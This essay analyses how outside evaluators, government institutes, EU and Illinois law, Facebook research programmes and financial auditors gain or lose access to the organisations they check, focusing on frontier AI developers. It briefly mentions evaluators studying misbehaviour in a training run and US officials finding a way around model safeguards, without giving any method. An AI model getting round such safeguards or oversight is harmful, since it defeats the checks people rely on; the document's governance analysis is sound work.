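OpenAI is a useful comparison because it faced many of the same pressures. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match Anthropic's pledge, and the company had signed the same accord and worked with METR for years. On 16 November it signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi, the agreements gave evaluators much less access than an employee has. The evaluators had no access to the company's internal chat, could talk only to certain people, and would not check whether OpenAI followed its own safety commitments.

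METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misbehaviour in a single training run, the company's largest so far using reinforcement learning. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests of its models' alignment, and it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo has a team of six and the most time, four months, and OpenAI cannot demand redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

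Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI had dismissed, wrote that in his last week there he saw outside evaluators negotiating over small improvements in access and scope. He said he had asked colleagues why the evaluators needed to negotiate when Altman had already promised them employee-like access, and that nobody had a good answer. Balesni was in dispute with OpenAI when he wrote this, but his account fits the narrow terms that followed.

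Anthropic and OpenAI had both made pledges, received press attention and worked with METR before, but their terms differed, which suggests that each developer's own aims mattered a great deal. Anthropic had proposed embedded evaluators as part of a public argument for slowing down, while OpenAI had agreed to match a competitor's proposal. OpenAI may also have been more worried about leaks, since it had just dismissed three researchers over how they handled sensitive information.

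METR therefore seems to have gained its better terms mainly because Anthropic wanted a trustworthy report and had learned to trust METR with its secrets. The pledge probably made it harder for Anthropic to back out at the last moment. METR's ability to leave mattered little, and most of these reasons could weaken if Anthropic's priorities changed. A contract that fixed the length of METR's access and its right to publish unfinished work would then protect METR better than goodwill would.

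## Government testing and audits required by law

METR can stay at Anthropic only as long as Anthropic wants it there. The British and American government institutes that test frontier models also rely on developers' consent. The European Union and Illinois now require some outside scrutiny. A developer under such a law must be evaluated, but it may still be able to choose a different evaluator.

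### What the British and American agreements contain

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "ongoing voluntary collaborations" in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has published memoranda with several developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) has no end date and commits neither side to any testing, though OpenAI and the government may expand OpenAI's existing partnership with AISI. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) runs for 36 months. Under it, Google DeepMind is to give AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models, although the wording does not guarantee access before release.

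These two memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding, and neither has a clause on early termination or on who may publish results. Either side could probably stop cooperating at any time without breaking the agreement, so a formal termination right would add little. Both memoranda allow for separate binding contracts, which may cover confidentiality and publication, but a search found no public ones.

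AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce. Silicon UK's *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government* describes how the two companies agreed in 2024 to give CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. The next year, CAISI authorised the company Scale AI to test models on its behalf. According to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*, developers that used this service could decide afterwards whether to share the results with government institutes.

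In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated its older ones. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers often remove or reduce a model's safeguards for these tests, and CAISI can run them in classified settings. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, did not announce how long the agreements last, how either side can end them or what CAISI may publish.

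Neither institute would gain much by leaving. If AISI stopped testing a developer's models in protest, the developer could still release them, and the British government would know less about systems that might threaten its own networks. AISI is the best-funded government body that regularly evaluates these models, according to *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, but like METR, it cannot use its money to replace access to the models.

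### How AISI lost access in September 2026

NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without a prior test by AISI and gave the institute no explanation. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold the model. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* notes that nobody had confirmed this. It also reports Anthropic's statement that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access for partners at home and abroad. The statement suggests that Anthropic was not making the decision alone.

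Three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep the new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Yet AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release earlier that month. American officials may have finished testing Astra sooner, or they may have applied the policy less consistently than the official suggested.

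In October the White House reversed its position after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* also attributes Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 to the American request. That fits the timing and Anthropic's statement, but Anthropic still has not publicly confirmed it.

If this account is right, the government that stopped the British tests was not a party to AISI's agreements with either company, so a stronger termination clause would not have helped AISI. Even a binding promise of access might have given way to pressure from the developer's own government. The developers also had little to lose, since they released their models without waiting for AISI. Britain got its access back through diplomacy, but Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed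 about the permanence of any outcome".

### How the prospect of a law can help

A tester with no legal powers can still gain leverage if developers think refusing it would lead to a law they dislike. In the invented example, the developer's stall payoff is 4 and the evaluator's is 1, and the evaluator gets 3.5. If refusing a government tester makes a new law 10 percentage points more likely, and that law would lower the developer's payoff by 10, the developer's stall payoff falls to 3 and the tester's share rises to 4.

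The threat of a testing law only works as leverage if the developer's refusal affects the chance of legislation. If lawmakers would pass the same law anyway, or would never pass one, refusing does not leave the developer worse off. The threat is also weaker against a developer that wants regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for legislation in a November essay, including testing and auditing, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The threat should therefore worry Anthropic less than it would worry a developer that opposes a testing law, although Anthropic might still fear a badly written one.

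CAISI's May agreements may be an example of this effect. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) says they were announced a day after reports that the Trump administration was considering an executive action on pre-clearance, meaning government approval of new models before release. But the agreements probably took longer than a day to negotiate, so the timing shows at most that developers may have known what the administration was considering.

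The US government can also use its other powers to pressure developers. In June 2026 it temporarily barred foreign users from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after officials found a way around the models' safeguards. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the government wider early access. Although CAISI may have no legal right to demand a model, it belongs to a government that can stop a developer from selling one abroad. AISI lacks comparable backing because the largest developers it tests are American.

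Legislation in Britain has become more likely since October. In November a House of Commons committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee listed the lack of legal powers to access models among ten weaknesses in British safeguards. It wants a new regulator that could require independent verification of safety claims and delay or prohibit a model's deployment.

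The government has so far been more cautious. In December, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asks companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He wants international agreement that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. Developers have some reason to think refusing now could count against them later, but Burnham is still asking for their cooperation.

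### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a legal power that AISI and CAISI lack, to evaluate general-purpose AI models (those that can do many kinds of tasks) on the European market. Under *Article 92*, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether its developer obeys the Act if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks, roughly the large-scale dangers of the most capable models, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts. The office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states.

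The AI Office may begin with what the Act calls a structured dialogue, asking the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. The Commission can then request access to the model, but it must give its legal basis and reasons, set a deadline, and warn the developer of the fines for refusing.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, access may include source code, the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and may extend to every level of access that the developer's employees have. The developer must not impose technical limits that seriously impede the evaluation. By contrast, METR and Redwood could not run the main model when they investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI.

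Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has been able to do so since 2 August 2026. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. A rich company might rather pay that than reveal something damaging. But in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage, the Commission can also keep a model off the European market if it finds initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. Refusing access might count as such a breach, but the Commission would still have to show urgency.

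The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and the developer cannot dismiss them. A developer can submit reasoned objections if it thinks an expert fails the criteria for independence or expertise. The Commission may end the appointment if the objections clearly prove this, if the expert's independence comes into serious doubt, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information. The regulation does not cover an expert's resignation. However, the Commission could appoint someone else and the developer would still have to provide access, so driving an expert away would probably only delay the evaluation.

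An expert's threat to resign would put more pressure on the Commission than on the developer. It might also have little influence on the public, because experts must keep sensitive information confidential.

The Commission may have trouble finding suitable experts. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, as well as any previous appointment by the Commission. Neither automatically disqualifies anyone, but such contracts could count against evaluators that have worked inside frontier companies, and those evaluators probably know the most about these companies.

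The Commission also has to decide to use its power, because Article 92 does not require an evaluation before every release. Most models could therefore reach the market without one. A developer could avoid the power by not offering a model in Europe, but it would lose European customers.

### External evaluators under the EU's Code of Practice

Developers can also sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the Act. Charnock and colleagues note that signatories must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the models the code covers. The developer chooses these evaluators and agrees terms with them, so it can replace one with another.

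The code does not require an external evaluator if a developer's model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the code's process. It also exempts a developer that searches early but fails to appoint anyone qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. The second exemption makes sense because a shortage of evaluators could otherwise delay a harmless release.

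But the same exception could weaken a joint refusal by evaluators. If every qualified organisation rejected a developer's publication terms, the developer might argue that it had searched and found nobody. The Commission could reply that a search on unreasonable terms is not genuine. But if it accepted the argument, the evaluators' refusal would have released the developer from the requirement.

### Who hires the auditor in Illinois

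Illinois's SB 315, passed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement applies from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that similar laws in California and New York do not require independent audits.

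The audit covers compliance, so it does not decide whether a model is safe to release. The auditor checks whether the developer meets its obligations under the Act and assesses its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* gives the standard as substantial compliance.

Several rules make the auditor more independent than an evaluator under an ordinary private contract. The law firm Wilson Sonsini writes that the developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of material it has published. A developer that showed the auditor only part of the relevant records, as OpenAI did at first in the Hugging Face investigation, would therefore break the law. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*,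 written before the governor signed the bill, says that the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, which cannot depend on the result. The technology supplier Carahsoft lists a requirement to publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. A search of legal commentary found no rule against dismissing an auditor and none on what happens if one resigns. The developer would presumably still need an audit each year, so it would have to find a replacement. The new auditor would have the same right to see records, but would have to start again and might not know why its predecessor left. The public might never find out either, because an auditor that leaves early may not have written a report to publish. The commentary mentions no requirement to explain the change, although some companies must do so when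 they replace their financial auditors.

A legal duty to undergo audits creates demand for them, but it strengthens an individual auditor's bargaining position only when that auditor is hard to replace. In the invented example, a law that lowered the developer's stall payoff to 0 would raise an irreplaceable auditor's share from 3.5 to 5.5. But if the developer could hire a rival and end up with 7.5, the first auditor would get only 2.5, with or without the law.

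Auditors may be hard to replace at first, since the law requires technical expertise in frontier AI safety and few organisations have it. They would also have more leverage late in the audit year, when a new firm might not have time to finish. Both advantages would shrink if more firms entered the market. Under the rule on fees, an auditor would be paid the same for good and bad findings, but might still worry about losing next year's contract over bad ones.

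### California, Connecticut and the federal proposals

California has focused on who qualifies as an evaluator. Its SB 813 sets up a system for designating independent verification organisations, expert bodies that check AI systems against set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues describe the main laws and proposals, which differ mostly in what they require of developers.

| Law or bill | What developers must do | What evaluators must do |
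|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 | Show competence and independence |
| California SB 813 | Nothing; they need not use a designated organisation | Obtain a state designation by 2028 if they want to act as one |
| California AB 1405 | Nothing; the registration rule applies to auditors | Register with the state by 2029 if they audit AI |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal bill) | Undergo an assessment every six months, if they are large frontier developers | Obtain a licence through the Department of Commerce |

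SB 813 does not require anyone to hire an evaluator, so it leaves dismissal and resignation mainly to private contracts. A developer that loses a designated organisation can hire another or do without. Designation might still help an evaluator negotiate if customers or insurers start to require it. AB 1405 could make it harder for a developer to replace a registered auditor with an unqualified firm, but registration does not protect the auditor's access to the developer.

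Under a pilot programme in Connecticut, the state itself can select up to five expert organisations to assess AI systems against standards it has set. If the state also decided which organisation assessed which developer, a developer could not easily replace one that criticised it. But the pilot is small and may reveal little about how a state would handle a dispute with a company as large as OpenAI.

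The FRONTIER AI Act would make assessments mandatory nationwide. Licensing would give the Department of Commerce some control over who could carry them out, but would not by itself stop a developer from switching to the most lenient licensed organisation.

### The White House Accord

Independent evaluation under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary, so a signatory could narrow an evaluation, dismiss the evaluator or stop using evaluators without breaking a law. An evaluator that resigned could point out that the developer had broken its promise, but the accord would not help it recover access or finish its work.

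The accord may still have more force than a company's own pledge, because the president signed it. After the export restrictions in June, developers know that his administration can make business difficult for them. But the administration would decide when to use that pressure, and it might care about some evaluations more than others, so an evaluator would gain leverage only if the administration took its side.

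### Cost, secrecy and state power

Compulsory evaluation takes money and time. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that embedded assessments may slow or displace other work at both organisations, and suggest standard contracts and dedicated company liaisons to reduce the burden. Illinois limits its requirement to large frontier developers, which can probably pay the fee more easily than they can spare senior staff. Kalkar and colleagues argue that not every AI tool needs independent verification, and that lawmakers should reserve it for uses where the risks justify it.

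The House of Commons committee argues that good safeguards would help the economy by making businesses more confident about using AI. It calculates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. This is an estimate of AI's contribution, so it does not show that the economic benefits of audits would exceed their cost. The argument about confidence is plausible, but it depends on audits being good enough for businesses to trust.

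Developers also worry about trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take off-site and making them wait before they join a competitor. The EU requires its experts to maintain security protocols, which the Commission must consider before appointing anyone.

However, the Commission can require a developer to switch off logs that would record the Commission's access to the model. This stops the developer from learning exactly what the evaluators test and preparing for it next time, but it also makes it harder to prove that a leak came from the evaluation. The reply to the secrecy objection therefore depends partly on how well the Commission itself protects information.

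The objection about state power is harder to answer, because the Commission can start an evaluation, choose the experts and fine the developer, which gives it a great deal of control over the outcome. Under the EU rules, the Commission must justify its request for access and give the developer at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings before imposing a fine. The developer can also challenge the decision in court. These protections are much stronger than anything an evaluator gets when a developer ends a private contract, although a court case could take far longer than a model's release.

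Governments may also use testing for purposes other than safety. A senior American official defended the delay to British testing partly on the grounds that "they're American companies". NIST lists a clear understanding of international AI competition among the benefits of CAISI's agreements. A government might have good security reasons for seeing a model first, but it could also use early access to help its own companies or pressure an ally.

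Dividing the work between several bodies would limit this danger. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to check systems against established criteria and lawmakers to decide which risks justify intervention. The House of Commons committee similarly proposes that ministers decide what risks are acceptable, AISI supply technical evidence and a separate regulator enforce the rules.

This could be difficult for AISI, which *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Developers have given AISI internal security information and early versions of their safeguards while it had no power to punish them. They might keep doing so if a separate regulator handled enforcement. But if that regulator could use everything AISI learned, developers might share only what the law required.

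## What happened when outside checkers left in other fields

Like AI evaluators, academics who study social media and accountants who audit companies need records that only the organisation they are checking can supply. In both fields, some checkers have left or threatened to leave, and the results are public. Foundations that did this with Facebook gained little. Auditors of listed companies have more leverage, largely because the law requires disclosures when an auditor leaves.

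### The funders' deadline at Social Science One

Social Science One was a programme to give academics access to Facebook's data on elections and democracy. Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford chaired it. When the programme launched in 2018, the Hewlett Foundation announced that a group of charitable foundations would pay for the research and Facebook would supply the data. The Social Science Research Council, an American nonprofit, organised peer review and paid the grants. In April 2019, *First Grants Announced for Independent Research on Social Media's Impact on Democracy* (Schrage and Nayak, 2019) named the first group of more than 60 researchers from 30 institutions.

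Each researcher's university signed a contract with Facebook, Social Science One's *Research Data Agreement*, which let either side leave on 30 days' written notice. But a university that left had to return or destroy Facebook's confidential data, whichever Facebook preferred, while Facebook lost only an outside study. Facebook alone could also cut off access immediately if a researcher broke any of the terms. The contract did not commit Facebook to supply any particular dataset, and whatever it supplied came "as is".

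The publication terms were better than many AI evaluators have had. Facebook could see drafts at least 30 days before publication, but only to check for confidential or personal information. Introducing the contract in *Research Data Agreement*, King and Persily stressed that Facebook had no right to approve findings, and promised that members of the programme's commission would say so publicly if Facebook abused its review. But researchers who were still waiting for their data could make little use of this freedom.

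The main dataset was supposed to cover web addresses that people had shared on Facebook. On 27 August 2019 the Council's president published part of a letter from the funders. They wrote that the 83 selected scholars had only a portion of the data they had expected, and that Facebook could not give a definite timetable for the rest (Nelson, 2019, *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson*). The funders recommended winding down the project if Facebook did not deliver the original data by 30 September. The Council immediately paused its reviews of proposals, but promised to pay current researchers their full grants whatever happened, so they would not lose money because of a threat aimed at Facebook.

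Facebook and Social Science One replied the same day in a joint statement. They thanked the funders for their help over a "planned one year term" and said the programme would continue. Researchers could apply for data even without a grant. Facebook therefore knew before the deadline that the programme's academic leaders would stay if the funders left.

### What Facebook delivered

On 18 September 2019, twelve days before the deadline, Social Science One announced a smaller dataset than the one Facebook had promised. Messing (2020), in *Facebook Condor URLs Data Release*, writes that his team at Facebook launched the full version on 17 January 2020, and the programme's co-chairs announced it on 13 February.

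| | Smaller dataset, September 2019 | Full dataset, early 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | About 32 million | 38 million |
| Period | January 2017 to February 2019 | January 2017 to July 2019 |
| Numbers in the dataset | 544 million | More than 10 trillion |
| What researchers could study | Public sharing, fact-checks and users' complaints about a link | Also what kinds of people saw, clicked on or reacted to a link |

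The funders did not think the smaller dataset was enough. In a statement issued on 1 October and updated on 13 December, the Hewlett Foundation welcomed the September release but said that the funders would not extend their support and that the original project would wind down by the end of 2019. The foundation still expected most scholars with accepted proposals to receive their money.

The academics were not satisfied either. On 11 December, Social Science One's *Public statement from the Co-Chairs and European Advisory Committee* called the smaller dataset "extremely limited in scientific value" and the situation untenable. The full data arrived five weeks later, about three and a half months after the funders' deadline.

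In *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, King and Persily (2020) write that they expected the work to take two months, but it took twenty. They spent most of that time negotiating over Facebook's increasingly cautious view of privacy law and waiting for the company to build secure systems. Facebook had recently paid a $5 billion fine after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of users. King and Persily disagreed with the company's lawyers, but acknowledged that they would not be the ones paying if they were wrong.

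The two sides settled on differential privacy, which adds random noise to data so that nobody can learn about an individual. The noise also made most findings less certain and ruled out some questions about small groups.

### What the threat achieved

The deadline may have sped up the September release, which came 22 days after the funders' letter became public. But three weeks is very little time to prepare a privacy-protected dataset of that size, so Facebook had probably done much of the work already. King and Persily's account of the delay does not mention the deadline.

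The threat failed to produce the full dataset on time. The funders had little that Facebook needed, because their money went to academics. Withdrawing it might embarrass Facebook but would not cost it any revenue, so in the bargaining model, Facebook's payoff from stalling hardly changed. Facebook also had a fine to worry about, which was a much bigger concern than any embarrassment the foundations could cause, and it lacked the systems to deliver the data quickly even if it wanted to.

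It is also unclear how much of a departure this was. Both Facebook and the Hewlett Foundation said the project had a planned end, so the funders were partly declining to renew a project that was about to finish. The funders gave up less, and Facebook lost less, than if the funders had cancelled the project halfway through.

The funders publicly explained why they were leaving, which was probably the most useful thing they did, because people would otherwise have had mainly the cheerful joint announcement to rely on. John Arnold, one of the funders, wrote that "little could be learned because of the data made available", according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Facebook Gives Researchers Too Little Data to Complete Project, Donor Says*. Another funder concluded in Omidyar Network's *A New Initiative to Explore the Impact of Social Media on Democracy* that future research should avoid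 depending on a private company's goodwill.

King and Persily stayed, criticised Facebook in public and eventually got the data. Their criticism doesn't deserve the credit, since a dataset that Facebook launched in January must have been well advanced by December. But because they had stayed, they could receive the data and let other researchers apply for access.

A group at Princeton is a clearer example of leaving over contract terms. It wanted data on political advertising from another Facebook programme, but the contract barred researchers from publishing confidential information. According to Digiday's *Princeton researchers ditch Facebook political ad project*, the team and the university's lawyers worried that Facebook could classify findings about how its advertising system worked as confidential and remove them. The researchers asked Facebook for clarification, then abandoned the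 project and described the problem on their blog. This ended their study but let other academics read about the clause before signing the same contract.

### The missing half of American users

In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the full dataset had a serious error. *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (Alba, 2021), in the New York Times, reported that the data covered only about half of the company's American users, those who had engaged with enough political pages to make their leanings clear. King said dozens of papers had relied on the data since February 2020, according to a news report excerpted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*.

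Facebook apologised by email and on a conference call with 47 people for giving researchers flawed data. ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021) credits Fabio Giglietto, an Italian professor, with first noticing the flaw. Giglietto had signed the December 2019 statement, which asked for independent auditors to verify platforms' data because every finding depended on trusting that the data were complete and accurate.

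The consequences varied between studies. In *Addendum to: Research note: Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) used the corrected data to repeat an analysis they had published weeks before the announcement. They had originally found that fake news received 10 percent of clicks in Facebook's dataset, against 2.5 percent in a representative sample. The correction lowered the first figure to 7 percent, so the dataset still exaggerated fake news's share of clicks, but by a factor of about three instead of four. They point out that the error had made Facebook look worse than it was. This suggests the error was accidental, since a company that wanted to mislead researchers would presumably have made itself look better.

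A right to leave could not have protected the researchers from this error, because they did not know about it for about a year and a half. They needed a way to check whether the data were complete. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood could use their random sample of message-board entries for such a check.

### Independence by permission

A larger study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election gave academics more control. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, the academics chose the questions and had the final say over the papers. Meta, Facebook's parent company, could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and could not censor results. Meta stressed in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that it had not paid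 the academics and that they had "full operational and intellectual independence".

The project also had an official observer, Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin. He observed more than 500 hours of meetings and held 41 interviews with Meta's researchers and members of the academic team. He published his conclusions in *Science*, then discussed them with Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Wagner thought the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but called it "independence by permission" and did not consider the project a model for later ones. Meta paid for the study and kept the raw data, so the academics had to work through its staff.

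Wagner's examples involve influence that would be hard to challenge under a contract. One team wanted network data (which users followed each other), and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data after all. Wagner could not tell whether someone had withheld information or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything more.

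Meta also influenced which papers came out first. Its researchers recommended starting with experiments that changed what people saw on the platforms, and they told Wagner they expected these to show the smallest effects. The academics agreed, partly because experiments were quicker to analyse. Many of the first headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for political polarisation. An academic who suspected Meta of planning this could not have cited a broken promise as a reason to leave.

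Objecting from inside the project worked at least once. Meta wanted its head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, to publish a statement about the findings before the papers appeared. The lead academics, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, objected strongly, and Meta waited. But the academics could not control what Clegg wrote, and both Wagner and *Science* thought he claimed more than the papers showed.

Companies can also end voluntary access when it no longer suits them. Social Science One had helped academics use CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts. Meta ended their access in 2024, during a US election campaign, and Tech Policy Press's *There Is More Online Election Discourse Than Ever But Researchers See Less* describes CrowdTangle's replacement as too limited to be adequate.

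### When an auditor cannot get the evidence

Financial auditors can refer to a written standard when a company withholds evidence. Their main product is an opinion on whether the company's accounts are reliable, and a "clean" opinion means they found no important problem. International Standard on Auditing 705, which many countries use in some form, sets out when an auditor must give something less than a clean opinion. Audits of US-listed companies follow separate but broadly similar standards.

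If managers will not let the auditor ask customers how much they owe the company, the auditor faces a scope limitation, meaning it cannot gather evidence it needs. Under ISA 705, the auditor first asks the managers to lift the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor normally reports the matter to the board and looks for other evidence, such as whether the customers later paid.

If that fails too, the auditor has to judge how much the missing evidence could matter. A possible error is material if it could affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. It is pervasive if it could extend well beyond particular items or affect a substantial part of the accounts.

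| Possible effect of the missing evidence | What the auditor must do |
|---|---|
| Material but not pervasive | Give a qualified opinion, which says that the accounts are reliable except for the possible effects of the problem |
| Material and pervasive | Withdraw, if this is practicable and the law allows it |
| Material and pervasive, but the auditor cannot withdraw | Disclaim an opinion, which means stating that it could not gather enough evidence to give one |

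An auditor that has nearly finished may complete what it can, publish a disclaimer that explains the restriction, and then leave. Before withdrawing, it must tell the board about any errors it has found that would have changed its opinion. A related standard, ISA 210, generally requires auditors to refuse a job if managers propose a restriction severe enough to lead to a disclaimer.

AI evaluators have improvised some of the same responses. Apollo has the right to say that OpenAI would not attest to something and that this limits its conclusions, which is rather like a qualified opinion. METR and Redwood said in their first draft on the Hugging Face incident that they could not draw confident conclusions, which resembled a disclaimer. But the evaluators had to negotiate what they could disclose, while financial auditors already have a professional duty to report serious limitations.

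These words can also do more harm to an audited company than to an AI developer. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) generally does not accept a listed company's annual accounts if the auditor has declined to give an opinion, or has qualified it because of a scope limitation. Banks often require audited accounts before they lend. Managers therefore have a strong reason to find the missing evidence before the auditor has to consider leaving.

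### What companies and auditors must disclose

When an auditor resigns or a company dismisses it, a company listed in the United States has four business days to tell the SEC on a public form. Item 4.01 of Form 8-K sets this duty, and Item 304 of Regulation S-K lists what the company must include:

- whether the auditor resigned, declined reappointment or was dismissed, and the date
- whether either of its last two annual reports contained an adverse, qualified or disclaimed opinion
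- any disagreement over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit that would have led the auditor to mention it in its report if they had not resolved it
- certain warnings from the auditor, for example that it could no longer rely on what managers told it

The company must also ask the former auditor for a letter saying whether the auditor agrees with this account, and must publish the letter. This makes it risky for managers to invent a harmless explanation. If there was a disagreement, the company must say whether it has allowed the former auditor to answer the new auditor's questions about it. The company must also disclose certain earlier consultations with the new auditor, including any about what opinion the auditor might give. This helps investors spot a company that has been looking for an auditor who will give a lenient opinion.

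In Britain, the departing auditor makes its own statement. Under section 519 of the Companies Act 2006, the auditor of a listed company must give its reasons whenever it leaves. Auditors of many other companies can leave without a statement in routine cases, such as at the end of their term. If the statement describes matters that shareholders or creditors should know about, the company has 14 days to send it to everyone entitled to the accounts or ask a court to block it. The court can do so if the auditor is using the statement to needlessly publicise defamatory claims. An auditor that resigns can also require the directors to call a shareholders' meeting to hear its explanation.

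Such a disclosure can matter a great deal, as it did at the computer company Super Micro. Its auditor, Ernst & Young, resigned on 24 October 2024. Six days later Super Micro filed a Form 8-K reporting that the auditor was "unwilling to be associated with the financial statements prepared by management", and the company's shares fell by about a third that day. A committee set up by the board later reported no evidence of misconduct by managers, and the next auditor gave the accounts a clean opinion. The disclosure did not prove fraud, but it alerted investors to a serious doubt within days of the resignation.

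The rules also give managers a reason to settle a dispute even if the auditor never mentions resigning, because managers can foresee the filing and the likely fall in the share price that would follow a resignation. In the bargaining model's terms, the auditor's departure would reduce what the company could get with a replacement.

However, the American rules have a large gap, because Item 304 does not require a company to explain every change of auditor. If there was no disagreement or other listed event, the filing can be short and uninformative. An auditor worried about a lawsuit may also choose its words cautiously or leave before a doubt becomes a formal disagreement.

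### Why an auditor may prefer to stay

Disclosure does not help if an auditor finds a problem and keeps quiet. Linda DeAngelo explained one reason an auditor might keep quiet in *Auditor Independence, "Low Balling", and Disclosure Regulation* (1981). An auditor spends extra time in its first year learning how a client works. A rival would have to do the same, and the client would also face costs if it switched. The existing auditor can therefore charge somewhat more than its later audits cost. Economists call this extra income a quasi-rent, and the auditor loses it if the client leaves.

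In an invented example, an audit costs 13 units in the first year and 10 in each later year. The auditor charges only 10 in the first year to win the client, then 11 a year for three years, and breaks even overall. After the first year, it has lost 3 units and can recover them only by keeping the client. If the client would dismiss it for reporting a problem, reporting one would cost the auditor 3 units of future profit.

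American regulators worried that low introductory fees made auditors less independent. DeAngelo argued that auditors charged low fees at first because they were competing for later profits, and that those profits were the real threat to independence. Once an auditor has taken the first-year loss, that loss should not affect what the auditor does next.

In a second paper that year, *Auditor Size and Audit Quality*, DeAngelo argued that other clients can have the opposite effect, giving the auditor a reason to report a problem. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that someone finds out if the auditor hides it. If the scandal would cost the auditor 50 units of profit from other clients, the expected cost of hiding the problem is 5. That is more than the profit from this client, so the auditor does better to report. If the scandal would cost only 20 units, the expected cost is 2, which is less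 than the profit from this client, so the auditor does better to hide the problem.

DeAngelo's argument does not apply to METR in this form, because METR earns no fees from developers. But a developer can also withhold future access after a harsh report, and METR and Redwood acknowledged that a similar concern affected their judgement at OpenAI. Few other developers could replace the lost access, so the evaluators' concern for their reputation with donors and the public would have to offset the fear of losing it. The argument would apply more directly to a small commercial evaluator with one large customer.

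### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

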